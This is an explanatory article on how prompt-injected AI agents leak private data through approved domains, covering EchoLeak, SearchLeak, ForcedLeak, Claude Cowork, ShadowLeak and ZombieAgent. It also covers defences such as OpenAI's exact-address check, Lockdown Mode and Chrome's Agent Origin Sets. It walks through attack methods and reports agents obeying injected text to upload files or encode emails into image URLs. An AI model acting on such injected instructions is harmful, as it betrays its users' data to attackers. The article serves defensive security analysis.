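Software that checks every hop of a redirect can refuse the second address before requesting it, but it cannot stop an approved server from passing the data on itself. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used approved domains to get private data out of AI products from Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic. The certificates were valid in every case, and each request went to the server named in its address. The companies had misjudged who could read the data once it arrived.

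### Images and content security policy

Three of the four leaks below used an image because, as with ChatGPT, an image's address can carry private data. The user's browser requests the image without a click. If an injected instruction has made the model put part of a private email in the address, the server's owner can read that text in the server's log, even if no image exists.

Browsers defend against this with content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a site sends with a page. The rules list the hosts from which the page may load each type of resource, such as images, scripts or fonts. The browser checks every address against the relevant list and blocks requests to hosts that aren't on it. On a page that displays an assistant's answers, the list of image hosts also determines where image requests can send data, though the page's developers may have thought of it only as a list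 of places to get pictures from.

A CSP covers only the requests that the browser makes. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* points out that an approved server may then contact another server, and the browser can't see that second request. A company that monitors its own network can't see it either if it happens in a vendor's data centre. A host name also doesn't show who controls a given space on a shared service. A CSP rule can specify a path too, but the browser ignores the path after a redirect.

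### EchoLeak: a Teams service that fetched outside addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email people who do, and Copilot may retrieve those emails when it looks for an answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that a single email could make Copilot leak other material from its context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

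The content security policy (CSP) on Copilot's page listed 29 allowed sources for images. Eleven were wildcards, which cover every host name under a domain. Most of the 29 were Microsoft's own services, including SharePoint, Teams and Bing. The policy stopped the obvious attack, because the browser refused to load an image from a domain that the researchers controlled.

Microsoft's list was safe only if data sent to a Microsoft service stayed there, but one part of Teams would fetch content from any outside address it received. The researchers got Copilot to write a Teams image address that contained their own server's address with the stolen text attached. The CSP allowed the browser to send the request to Teams, which then passed the text on to the researchers' server. They had already found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's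 SharePoint site. With Teams, the victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Two other defences had failed first. A filter meant to detect prompt injection missed the email because the email was worded like a request to the employee. Software that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some ways of writing a link.

According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, Microsoft made the first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, a month before Aim Labs published its findings. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They report that Copilot now strips incoming mail of embedded images and the kind of link its filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work.

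As far as anyone knows, this was only a demonstration. According to SC Media, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft is well placed to know, because the data would have passed through its own service, but outsiders mostly can't check its claims.

### SearchLeak: Bing's image search

A year later, Copilot's list failed in the same way through a different entry, Bing, which was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. *SearchLeak* (2026), a report from the data-security company Varonis, describes how the company's researchers got data out through Bing's image search.

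Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture to search with, and Bing's server then fetches that picture. Approving Bing looks reasonable for a page that shows search results, but as with Teams, Microsoft's server contacted whatever address the request contained, and the browser could not control that fetch.

In the demonstration, the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real Copilot search page. Copilot treated the search query in the link as instructions, looked through the victim's mailbox and wrote the subject line of an email into an image address. Subject lines often contain login codes. A Microsoft safeguard turned image code in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser had already requested the image while the answer was still appearing on the screen.

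Microsoft's reputation helped the attacker both deliver the link and extract the data. The Next Web notes that phishing filters were unlikely to flag a link to a real Microsoft address, and the data then left through another Microsoft domain.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but the numerical severity scores were lower, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* says that Microsoft again fixed the problem on its own servers. There was no public evidence of real attacks when Varonis published its findings in June, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026).

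Varonis advises companies to check their allowlists for domains that fetch URLs supplied by users. If Microsoft had done this for Copilot after EchoLeak, it would probably have found Bing's image search, a public feature.

### ForcedLeak: a domain for five dollars

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies let strangers add to those records through a web form, for example by leaving a name and a question at a trade-fair stand. The security firm Noma reported in July 2025 that an attacker could use such a form to steal other people's details. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a post on a security forum, reproduces Noma's report.

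Agentforce's CSP had 22 entries for image hosts, 15 of them wildcards. Most were for domains belonging to Salesforce or its subsidiary Slack. One Salesforce domain stayed on the list after its registration expired, and Noma bought it for five dollars.

The researchers then submitted an enquiry through a form Noma had set up for the test, with instructions in the description field. Acting as an employee, they asked Agentforce to deal with it. The agent looked up the email addresses of other prospective customers and put them into the URL of an image on the lapsed domain, where Noma's server recorded them. The domain was still for sale when the researchers looked, which suggests that no attacker was using it at the time.

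They may not have needed to buy anything, because the list also had wildcards for Amazon's cloud and for Cloudinary, an image-hosting service, and anyone can rent space on either.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and began to enforce a second list, called Trusted URLs, on what its agents write. An agent can no longer output an address outside that list, so the check happens before the answer reaches a browser. Salesforce described the list as a defence for cases where a prompt injection has already succeeded. In the same article, Ravia called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak. The two attacks used similar injections and images, but Microsoft had to change how working services behaved together, whereas Salesforce's main failure was losing track of a domain it used to own.

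### Claude Cowork: another customer's account

Cowork, an agent that Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, works on files in a folder the user chooses. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only a short list of domains. One of them is the domain of Anthropic's API, which lets other programs use the company's models and store files.

A file uploaded to Anthropic's API goes to the account whose key is sent with the request. Many customers use the API, so that account may be an attacker's. The API still looks like one of the safest entries an allowlist could have, because Cowork's users already trust Anthropic with their files.

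*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security firm PromptArmor published two days after Cowork's release, demonstrates such a leak. The user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a document with hidden text, which included the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to that account without asking for approval. The attacker could then ask Claude about the estimate.

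The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor considered Opus 4.5 more resistant to prompt injection, but in a second test Opus sent customer records to an attacker's account by the same route.

The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness to Anthropic in 2025, before Cowork existed, and Anthropic closed the report. In an update dated 30 October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* says Anthropic confirmed that it should not have done so. The weakness was still there when Cowork came out. Anthropic advised Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with the developer Simon Willison that it was unfair to ask people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions.

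According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. Another possible fix is to refuse any upload that carries a key other than the user's own. Cowork could then still reach Anthropic, but an injected instruction could not choose which account received the files.

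### Shared, lapsed and writable domains

The two Copilot leaks depended on services that relay requests, so they closely resemble open redirects. The Salesforce and Anthropic allowlists failed because attackers could receive data at an approved address. This can happen when many customers share a domain, when the domain has changed owners, or when its services accept data from anyone with an account.

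On a shared domain, each customer gets a separate host name. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose agent needs one storage area on Amazon's cloud. If the developer approves Amazon's entire hosting domain, an attacker can rent another storage area there and receive data in it. Every organisation that uses SharePoint also has a host name under the same domain, so Copilot's CSP allowed the attacker's SharePoint site. Approving only the host name that the agent needs blocks other customers' host names.

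A domain can get a new owner if the current one sells it or forgets to renew it. An allowlist entry doesn't record who owned the domain when it was added, and checking for a valid certificate won't expose the change, because the new owner can easily get one. A company can avoid this problem with its own domains by keeping a register of them and checking it against the allowlist. It has less control over other people's domains and might not hear that one has lapsed.

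Services that accept data from anyone are harder to control with an allowlist, because the user and the attacker may send data to the same host name, and even an entry for that exact name allows both. For instance, a coding agent often needs to download from GitHub or the package registry npm, but PromptArmor warns that an injected instruction could make the agent publish private data on either site.

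Willison has collected several such cases. In January 2026, the email assistant Superhuman was found to allow images from Google Docs' domain, which also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read what people submit. A demonstration used this to send an attacker the contents of dozens of emails. Superhuman issued a fix, and Willison praised the company for treating the report as urgent. In late 2025, the default list of allowed domains in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a service built to show people the requests sent to an address they have created. Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix.

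Developers can sometimes limit what an agent does on a service it can write to, for example by allowing downloads from npm but not uploads. They can also check which account a request uses. OpenAI checks exact URLs instead of domains.

### Why wildcards make this worse

Suppose the kettle shop stores its product photographs with a cloud provider. A developer notices that the photographs don't load in the agent's browser and approves everything under the provider's domain. The photographs now load, but the allowlist also covers every other customer of the provider, including anyone who signs up later.

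If a whole domain registration lapses, a wildcard makes little difference, because the new owner can create any host name under the domain, including one that a developer approved by name. A wildcard adds more risk when the domain hasn't lapsed. A company may stop renting a server but leave an old host name pointing to it. If someone else can then rent the same space, they take over the host name while the company still owns the domain. A wildcard approves these forgotten host names too, while an exact list includes only those that someone had a reason to add.

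Wildcards also allow writable services that the developer didn't expect. A large company may offer documents, forms, file storage and link previews under one domain, and it can add more services at any time. A developer who approved the domain for its documents may never hear about them.

Developers still have good reasons to use wildcards. Microsoft could hardly name every customer's SharePoint site in one policy, and cloud services often change their host names, so exact lists break more often and someone has to repair them. For SharePoint, a policy could perhaps include only the host name of the Copilot user's organisation, but this would require a separate list for each organisation.

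Allowlisting only exact host names would not have prevented two of the four leaks. Bing's image search runs on Bing's main site, and Cowork's allowlist entry was for a single host that the product presumably needed. To prevent these leaks, both allowlists would have had to limit what the agent could do at the approved host.

### What a short list does prevent

Defenders of allowlists can point out that all four attacks required an unusual opening. Ravia describes how Aim Labs searched laboriously through Microsoft's approved services before finding one that would relay data. Without an allowlist, the researchers could have sent everything straight to their own server. trackr.live argues that developers can list the few places an agent needs to contact more easily than every way to phrase an injection, which is impossible to list in full.

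*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, compared an allowlist with other defences. The agent ran entirely on the researchers' own machines and used Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers put an invented secret in its context. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the software automatically added the page's title, description and text to the context. That material included an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server.

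The researchers put the instruction in one of four parts of the page, led the agent there directly or through redirects, and had it send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 attack runs, or 88.1 percent. It did so in 238 of the 240 runs where it had to send the secret whole, but in only 185 of the 240 where it had to split the secret, probably because small models are worse at following instructions with several steps. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the user's summary looked normal, so a safety check of only the final answer would have missed them.

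The figures on how much of the split secret escaped look wrong. Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained sensitive data in 26.3 percent of these runs, but that at least one of the first three requests did in only 15.8 percent. By their definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, because the first three requests include the first one.

To compare defences, they ran the same attack 30 times against each one. It was one of the attacks that had always worked, with the instruction in the body of the page and the secret sent whole.

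| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 |
| An order to the model never to follow instructions from web pages | 20 |
| The tags and the order together | 17 |
| A filter for suspicious-looking addresses | 0 |
| A filter for addresses containing words such as "password" | 0 |
| A domain allowlist | 0 |

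With the allowlist in place, the model followed the injection and tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model.

The zero is much weaker evidence about how well allowlists work in practice. The test list had four exact host names and no wildcards, and Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was plainly outside it, so software that compares names correctly was almost certain to block it. The attacker's address was also easy for the suspicious-address filter to catch because it contained one of the words the filter looked for. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could use hacked legitimate sites, abandoned host names or open redirects. Their experiment included nothing like the Teams relay or Anthropic's shared API.

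The 88 percent figure is also a poor estimate of how often commercial agents would leak data. To favour the attacker, the researchers placed the secret in plain view and gave the model only minimal instructions. They tested only one small model, and they argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because such models use tools more reliably and follow instructions better. In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, smaller models complied most often, which suggests the opposite, but the injected instructions and the tasks were different.

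### Choosing the entries

The protection therefore depends mostly on which domains are on the list. PromptArmor suggests asking several questions before approving a domain for an agent that handles sensitive data. Could an attacker obtain a host name under it? Could an injected instruction submit data there with an attacker's key, or to a form or page that an attacker can read? Is its owner untrustworthy? The Copilot leaks are a reason to also ask whether any service on the domain will contact other addresses on request.

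Answering these questions for a large company's domain can take real work, and the answers may change when the company launches a product. Willison calls it a "tricky proposition" to find domains that absolutely can't leak data. A developer can reduce the work by approving fewer domains. For images, CSP has a report-only mode, in which the browser reports each request that the proposed list would block but still sends the request, so the mode gives no protection. trackr.live recommends running it long enough to include occasional tasks, such as quarterly reports, so that the developer can base the list on what the agent actually uses.

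Vendors' instructions don't always encourage this kind of care. Agentforce Coworker, a newer Salesforce product, sensibly removes all web addresses from its output until an administrator approves them. But Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs' domain as its sample entry, and Superhuman's emails leaked through that domain. An administrator may well need to approve it so that the agent can link to the company's documents. PromptArmor recommends using the same settings page to refuse images from an approved domain unless the agent needs to display them. With images refused, an answer could still include a link to an attacker's form, but the data would leave only if somebody clicked on it.

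## OpenAI's check of exact addresses instead of domains

In three of the four leaks above, the data leaked through an address that the model had just made up on an approved domain. OpenAI's current defence for ChatGPT checks the whole address, not just its domain. ChatGPT can freely load any address that OpenAI has already found, in exactly that form, on the public web. An address that the model has just made up will normally fail this check.

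### How the check works

OpenAI described the design in January 2026, in a short article and a longer technical paper. The company runs a crawler, which finds public pages as a search engine does and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or an image automatically, the software checks whether the exact address is in that record. If it is, the page or image loads. Otherwise the software either tells the model to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still open the link. According to Embrace The Red, researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user has typed into the chat.

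The kettle shop's product page would probably pass, since a crawler can easily find it. If a malicious review led the model to add the user's home address to the end of the link, the altered link would no longer match one the crawler had found, even though the domain was the same.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites: a listed site can redirect to an unlisted one, and a strict list would cause false alarms because people visit far more sites than it could include. Checking the exact address removes much of the danger of redirects, because a site can forward only the information it has, and an address from the crawler's record gives it no new information about the user. A site where the user is logged in has more information to forward.

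### Testing the argument

The case for the check has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The crawler recorded this address without seeing anything from the user's conversation.
2. The agent requests exactly that address, with nothing added or changed.
3. Therefore the address contains no text that anyone has newly inserted from the conversation.

The conclusion follows even if the site is dishonest and the model falls for prompt injection. An attacker who has completely fooled the model still needs the user's approval to get a newly written address past the check.

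Instructions to the model are far less dependable. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested injected requests to reveal a secret and found that a broad instruction to keep it confidential "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9 percent to zero. When the instruction named specific behaviours but omitted the broad clause, the rate rose to 48.8 percent.

The first premise shows only that the address doesn't depend on the conversation, and a public address can still contain somebody's secret. For *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected about 6.1 million addresses from security scanners, web archives and sites where people paste text. Their software flagged 12,331 potential leaks, including 26 password-reset links and 83 keys for online services. Email providers often forward suspicious links to scanning services, which may publish them, so a private link can become public without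 its recipient doing anything.

About 0.2 percent of the addresses were flagged, but this isn't an estimate for the whole web, because the researchers deliberately searched for risky domains and keywords. Manual checks found that 10 to 15 percent of the flagged items in most categories were false alarms. The study also didn't examine OpenAI's index. Its findings still explain why OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. An agent that opened one of these links would add nothing from the conversation to the address, but it could still do harm if the link changed an account or approved a document.

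The choice of which known address to open can also convey a little information, as both OpenAI's paper and Embrace The Red acknowledge.

The second premise concerns only the address, and a request can carry data in other ways. Claude Cowork leaked a loan estimate by uploading the file to an address that all of Anthropic's API customers could use. An exact-address check would have approved that address if it was in the index. The same check would probably have stopped the leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agentforce, because the private text was in the address.

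Data may also leave without the agent fetching a page. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had finished fixing the leak by 20 February. OpenAI's guarantee covers only data that leaks quietly through the URL when the agent fetches something.

A match in the index is also no reason to believe the page or follow its instructions, and OpenAI does not claim that it is. The Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles that Zhang and colleagues studied are public, so a crawler could record their addresses. If someone added a recommendation for an invented product to one of those pages, the address would stay the same and ChatGPT could still load it. A customer's review on the kettle page would reach the model in the same way, whatever it told the model to do.

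### From the first reports to the 2026 design

Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that an injected instruction could make ChatGPT leak data through an image. OpenAI had no programme for rewarding such reports, and he found little interest there in fixing the problem. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness, and Microsoft blocked most outside images that May.

OpenAI introduced its first fix, the url_safe check, in December 2023. Willison welcomed the check in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* but thought it odd that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from other sites. Outsiders could not tell how the check worked, and the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. Rehberger reported several ways around it in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. Tenable reported the Bing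 bypass two months later.

These repairs focused on what ChatGPT displayed to the user. In June 2025 the security company Radware reported a leak through pages that ChatGPT opened for itself. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour researching a question. The researchers connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and sent the account an email containing instructions. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent also read the researchers' email and sent an employee's name and address to their server.

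The request came from OpenAI's computers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it on its own network. Radware found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open, although ChatGPT already restricted the images it displayed.

This was the email about a company restructuring that OpenAI later used as an example of social engineering. Radware says its final method worked every time, whereas OpenAI gives a success rate of 50 percent. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware wrote several. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

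OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it was given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that the researchers could still extract data without changing any addresses. They also showed that instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory could continue the leak in later conversations. Radware reported the new attack on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

The earlier rule prevented the model from altering an address but did not take into account who had supplied it. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI responded by restricting links from emails. Such a link was allowed if, for instance, it appeared in a well-known public index. Six weeks later, OpenAI published the design based on its own crawler.

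Anthropic, like OpenAI, had trusted addresses that an attacker could supply. Its rule is that Claude may fetch only addresses already in the conversation. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer despite this rule. Claude had also been allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Anthropic removed that permission.

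Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT now resists this kind of attack. In August 2026, *The Framing Gap* reported no leaks in 48 valid trials of ChatGPT, while the model leaked in up to 100 percent of trials through the API. If the trials were independent, the true leak rate in ChatGPT could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, so they did not attribute the result to a particular defence. The address check may have helped, but so may the model's training or another part of the product.

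### Missing pages and repeated warnings

A crawler needs time to find a new page, and it should never find a page meant for one person. An agent asked about this morning's news may therefore have to use a slightly older article, and an agent asked about a kettle delivery may have no substitute for the private tracking page. Some ordinary tasks, such as searching a shop for kettles under a certain price, also require a new address. The user can supply or approve these addresses, but doing so repeatedly makes the agent less helpful and gives the user more warnings to read.

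People who see many warnings may stop reading them. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. It involved 1,053 paid developers who were approving a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it.

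Anthropic used the result to support Claude Code's auto mode, which it said would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still miss 11 percent.

The test involved commands rather than links, and some participants may have been less careful in a paid session than they would be with their own files. The result therefore doesn't show that 86 percent of ChatGPT's users would approve a leak. Still, it is a good reason to treat the user's approval as a weak last defence.

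The frequency and content of the warnings probably matter a great deal. OpenAI tries to avoid some warnings by having the agent look for another source. OpenAI says that when a warning does appear, it may show the information that would leave the conversation. A person should find it easier to judge a warning that displays their home address than one that only describes a link as unverified.

### Relying on OpenAI's index

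An exact-address check still requires users to trust OpenAI to keep its crawler separate from conversations and to compare addresses correctly, though they no longer rely on someone's opinion of each website. OpenAI operates both the crawler and ChatGPT, so this separation depends on its internal controls. If addresses from private conversations entered the index by mistake, the check could approve an address containing a user's data.

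Outsiders can test whether ChatGPT opens a particular link, but that tells them little about how the address entered the index. In 2023 Rehberger wondered whether the check used Bing's index, and it wasn't clear until the later paper that OpenAI had its own. Domain owners can learn much more from Certificate Transparency, because anyone can inspect its logs. Publishing an index of web addresses in the same way might expose the private links in it, so an outside audit of how OpenAI builds the index would probably be safer.

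OpenAI's staff also have to apply the check everywhere it is needed. Rehberger warned that some of the company's developers might not know about it. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs Unpatched Data Exfiltration* gives an example from OpenAI's developer website, where viewing a conversation log could leak data that the developer's own application had blocked. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying the check, now called Safe Url, to bookmarks and page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

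### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has since added a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive information. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a website's owner can't learn anything from which page the agent reads.

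Users give up a good deal of functionality in Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing. Deep Research and agent mode do not work, and ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers. An injected instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Data may still escape through connected apps that an organisation has enabled, and the mode does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

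OpenAI says most people don't need Lockdown Mode. Willison approved of it because it enforces its limits without relying on a model's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. That inference seems fair, since the ordinary address check still allows live requests and lets users approve links that fail it. A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat when a task needs a live page, but that chat then has only the ordinary protections.

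## Browser agents confined to the sites a task needs

Checking exact addresses limits what an agent can give away by loading a page, but an agent built into a browser can also type into forms and press buttons on sites where the user is logged in. These may include the user's email, bank and shopping sites. Browsers normally keep such sites apart, and an agent that works across them can undo that separation. Google tries to limit this in Chrome by making a new list of permitted sites for each task.

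### How browsers keep sites apart

The same-origin policy dates from 1995, according to a news article from the University of Washington. When a browser loads a page, it labels the page's scripts (small programs that run inside the page) and data with the page's origin. When a script requests data, the browser compares their labels and blocks the request unless the scheme, host name and port all match.

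The policy also applies within a single page. Many pages contain iframes, which display content from somewhere else, such as an advertisement. A reader sees one page, but the policy stops the advertisement's scripts from reading the email displayed next to it.

Browsers let users move data between sites themselves, for example by copying an order number from an email into a shop's form. An agent can do the same, but it may be acting on text a stranger wrote. It reads the email and the shop's page into one context, where the browser's labels for which site the data came from no longer apply. If the model follows an instruction on the shop's page, that instruction works like a script that can also read the email.

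Data can cross between sites even without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, on a site that displayed a page of private information from another site in a frame. When asked to summarise everything on the page and type the summary into a text box on the outer site, the agent copied private data into the box every time. No data crossed when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained hostile text.

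### The seven-browser study

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how the agents in seven commercial browsers handle this. They built harmless test pages on two domains and asked the agents to summarise pages, read other tabs and fill in text boxes. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

| Browser | Read frames from other origins | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
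|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, after a late-January update | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

In the test reported in the last column, the user's prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed, so the test measured only whether the agent would act on page text at all. A refusal doesn't show that the agent would resist a better attack.

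Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack on Atlas in agent mode stole data in both directions between a web page and a frame embedded in it from another origin. In one version the page obtained the frame's contents, and in the other the frame obtained the page's contents, as if an advertisement had copied the email beside it. The second version is more worrying because most sites with private information already prevent other sites from embedding it in a frame.

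The researchers had no working injection for Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Comet, and did not try to develop one. They concluded that the separation between sites in all four browsers depended on the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The same weakness could let a hostile page make the agent submit a form on another site. Claude for Chrome carries an extra risk because it can run new scripts inside other sites' pages, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against it.

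Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory, which can happen without an injection. Each test page mentioned animals that a fictional Alice liked, and near the end of the experiments Comet could list seven of them from past conversations and pages. A false statement on a hostile page could enter the same memory. The researchers worry that an agent might recognise a phishing page but later give the user the phone number that page listed for the bank.

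The browser makers had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the study. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, does not name the products tested because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

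OpenAI's objection was partly valid, since a real theft needs an injection that works while the user is asking for something ordinary. Wang and colleagues tested this a few months later. Their user first had the agent handle private information on one page, then gave it a harmless task on a second page that contained hostile text. In total, Atlas typed exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. The exact rates aren't reliable, because the pages were imitations of real sites and the researchers ran each combination of sites only three times in these browsers. But the rates are far too high for a developer to rely on the model alone.

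The safest browsers in the seven-browser study were also the least useful. Firefox gave its agent only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the university that these browsers "aren't ready for the public".

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced Google's design in December 2025, shortly before the study. The design limits the agent to origins related to the user's task and keeps two lists, called Agent Origin Sets, for each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable origins. If a frame comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome does not show it to the model.

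The Gemini model that reads pages and plans the next step can propose a new origin but can't add one. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. For a new page, this check is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, a second model that approves or rejects the planner's actions. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Chrome runs the same check when a page, rather than the model, sends the browser to a new origin. Chrome also restricts addresses the model writes to known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

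Suppose a user asks Chrome to find the kettle that a consumer magazine rates best and order it from the shop. Under the full design, the task might go like this:

1. The planner proposes the magazine's site and the shop's site. The gating function accepts both, the magazine for reading only and the shop for reading and writing.
2. The agent reads the magazine's ratings. The page also has an advertisement in a frame from a third origin, which Chrome hides from the model.
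3. The agent goes to the shop and searches for the kettle. The critic checks that each action serves the user's request.
4. A customer's review tells AI assistants to open the user's webmail. If the planner falls for this, the gating function should refuse, because nobody needs webmail to order this kettle.
5. The agent puts the kettle in the basket. If the shop requires a login, Chrome asks the user before its password manager signs in. The model has no direct access to the password.
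6. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to approve or complete the purchase.

Chrome also prompts the user for consent before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. The agent is also supposed to request consent before it sends a message, though Parker says only that it "will try to pause".

### Relevance instead of reputation

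In the kettle example, a standing allowlist might well include the webmail site, which is reputable and useful for other tasks, and omit the magazine because nobody had thought to add it. Chrome's list depends on what the user has asked for, so a site gets no access merely for being well known. The list also lasts only for the session, so it would not keep a domain that someone approved years ago and later let lapse, like the one in Salesforce's policy.

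The main disadvantage is that nobody can inspect the list in advance. A model makes it during the task and can misjudge what is relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome judges relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. Google responds that the gating function doesn't receive web page content. This helps, but the planner does receive it and chooses which origins to propose, so a hostile page might lead it to propose a site that sounds relevant.

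A site can also be relevant to a task and still be dishonest. A fraudulent shop that advertises cheap kettles is as relevant to the request as an honest one. Chrome has other defences against fraud, including its usual scam scans and a classifier that checks each page for prompt injection.

### What Google shipped

Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. Parker had said that the first version would track only the read-writable origins. That version could therefore limit where the agent acted, but it lacked the separate limit on what the agent read. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other origins, which the full design would hide unless they were relevant.

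The code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, gives more detail. In a copy from June 2026, the browser makes these checks when the agent is about to move to another page:

1. A company's own policy, or a safety list that Google supplies, can allow or block the move outright.
2. If neither applies, a move within the same origin goes ahead.
3. For any other origin, Chrome checks whether the site is sensitive. If so, it asks the user, unless the user has already approved that site.
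4. If the site is not sensitive and the task has already gained access to it, the move goes ahead.
5. For a new origin, Chrome can ask Google's server, ask the user or simply continue.

Chromium's default settings use the last option, so the agent can move to a new, non-sensitive origin without this final check. Google can change the settings remotely, so Chrome users may have different ones. Notes in Chromium also describe a trial mode in which the browser queries the server about a new origin but only records the answer, without acting on it. While the final check is off or in trial mode, other defences, such as the critic or the list of sensitive sites, would have to stop the detour to the webmail site. The checks also apply only to the main page, not to the frames inside it.

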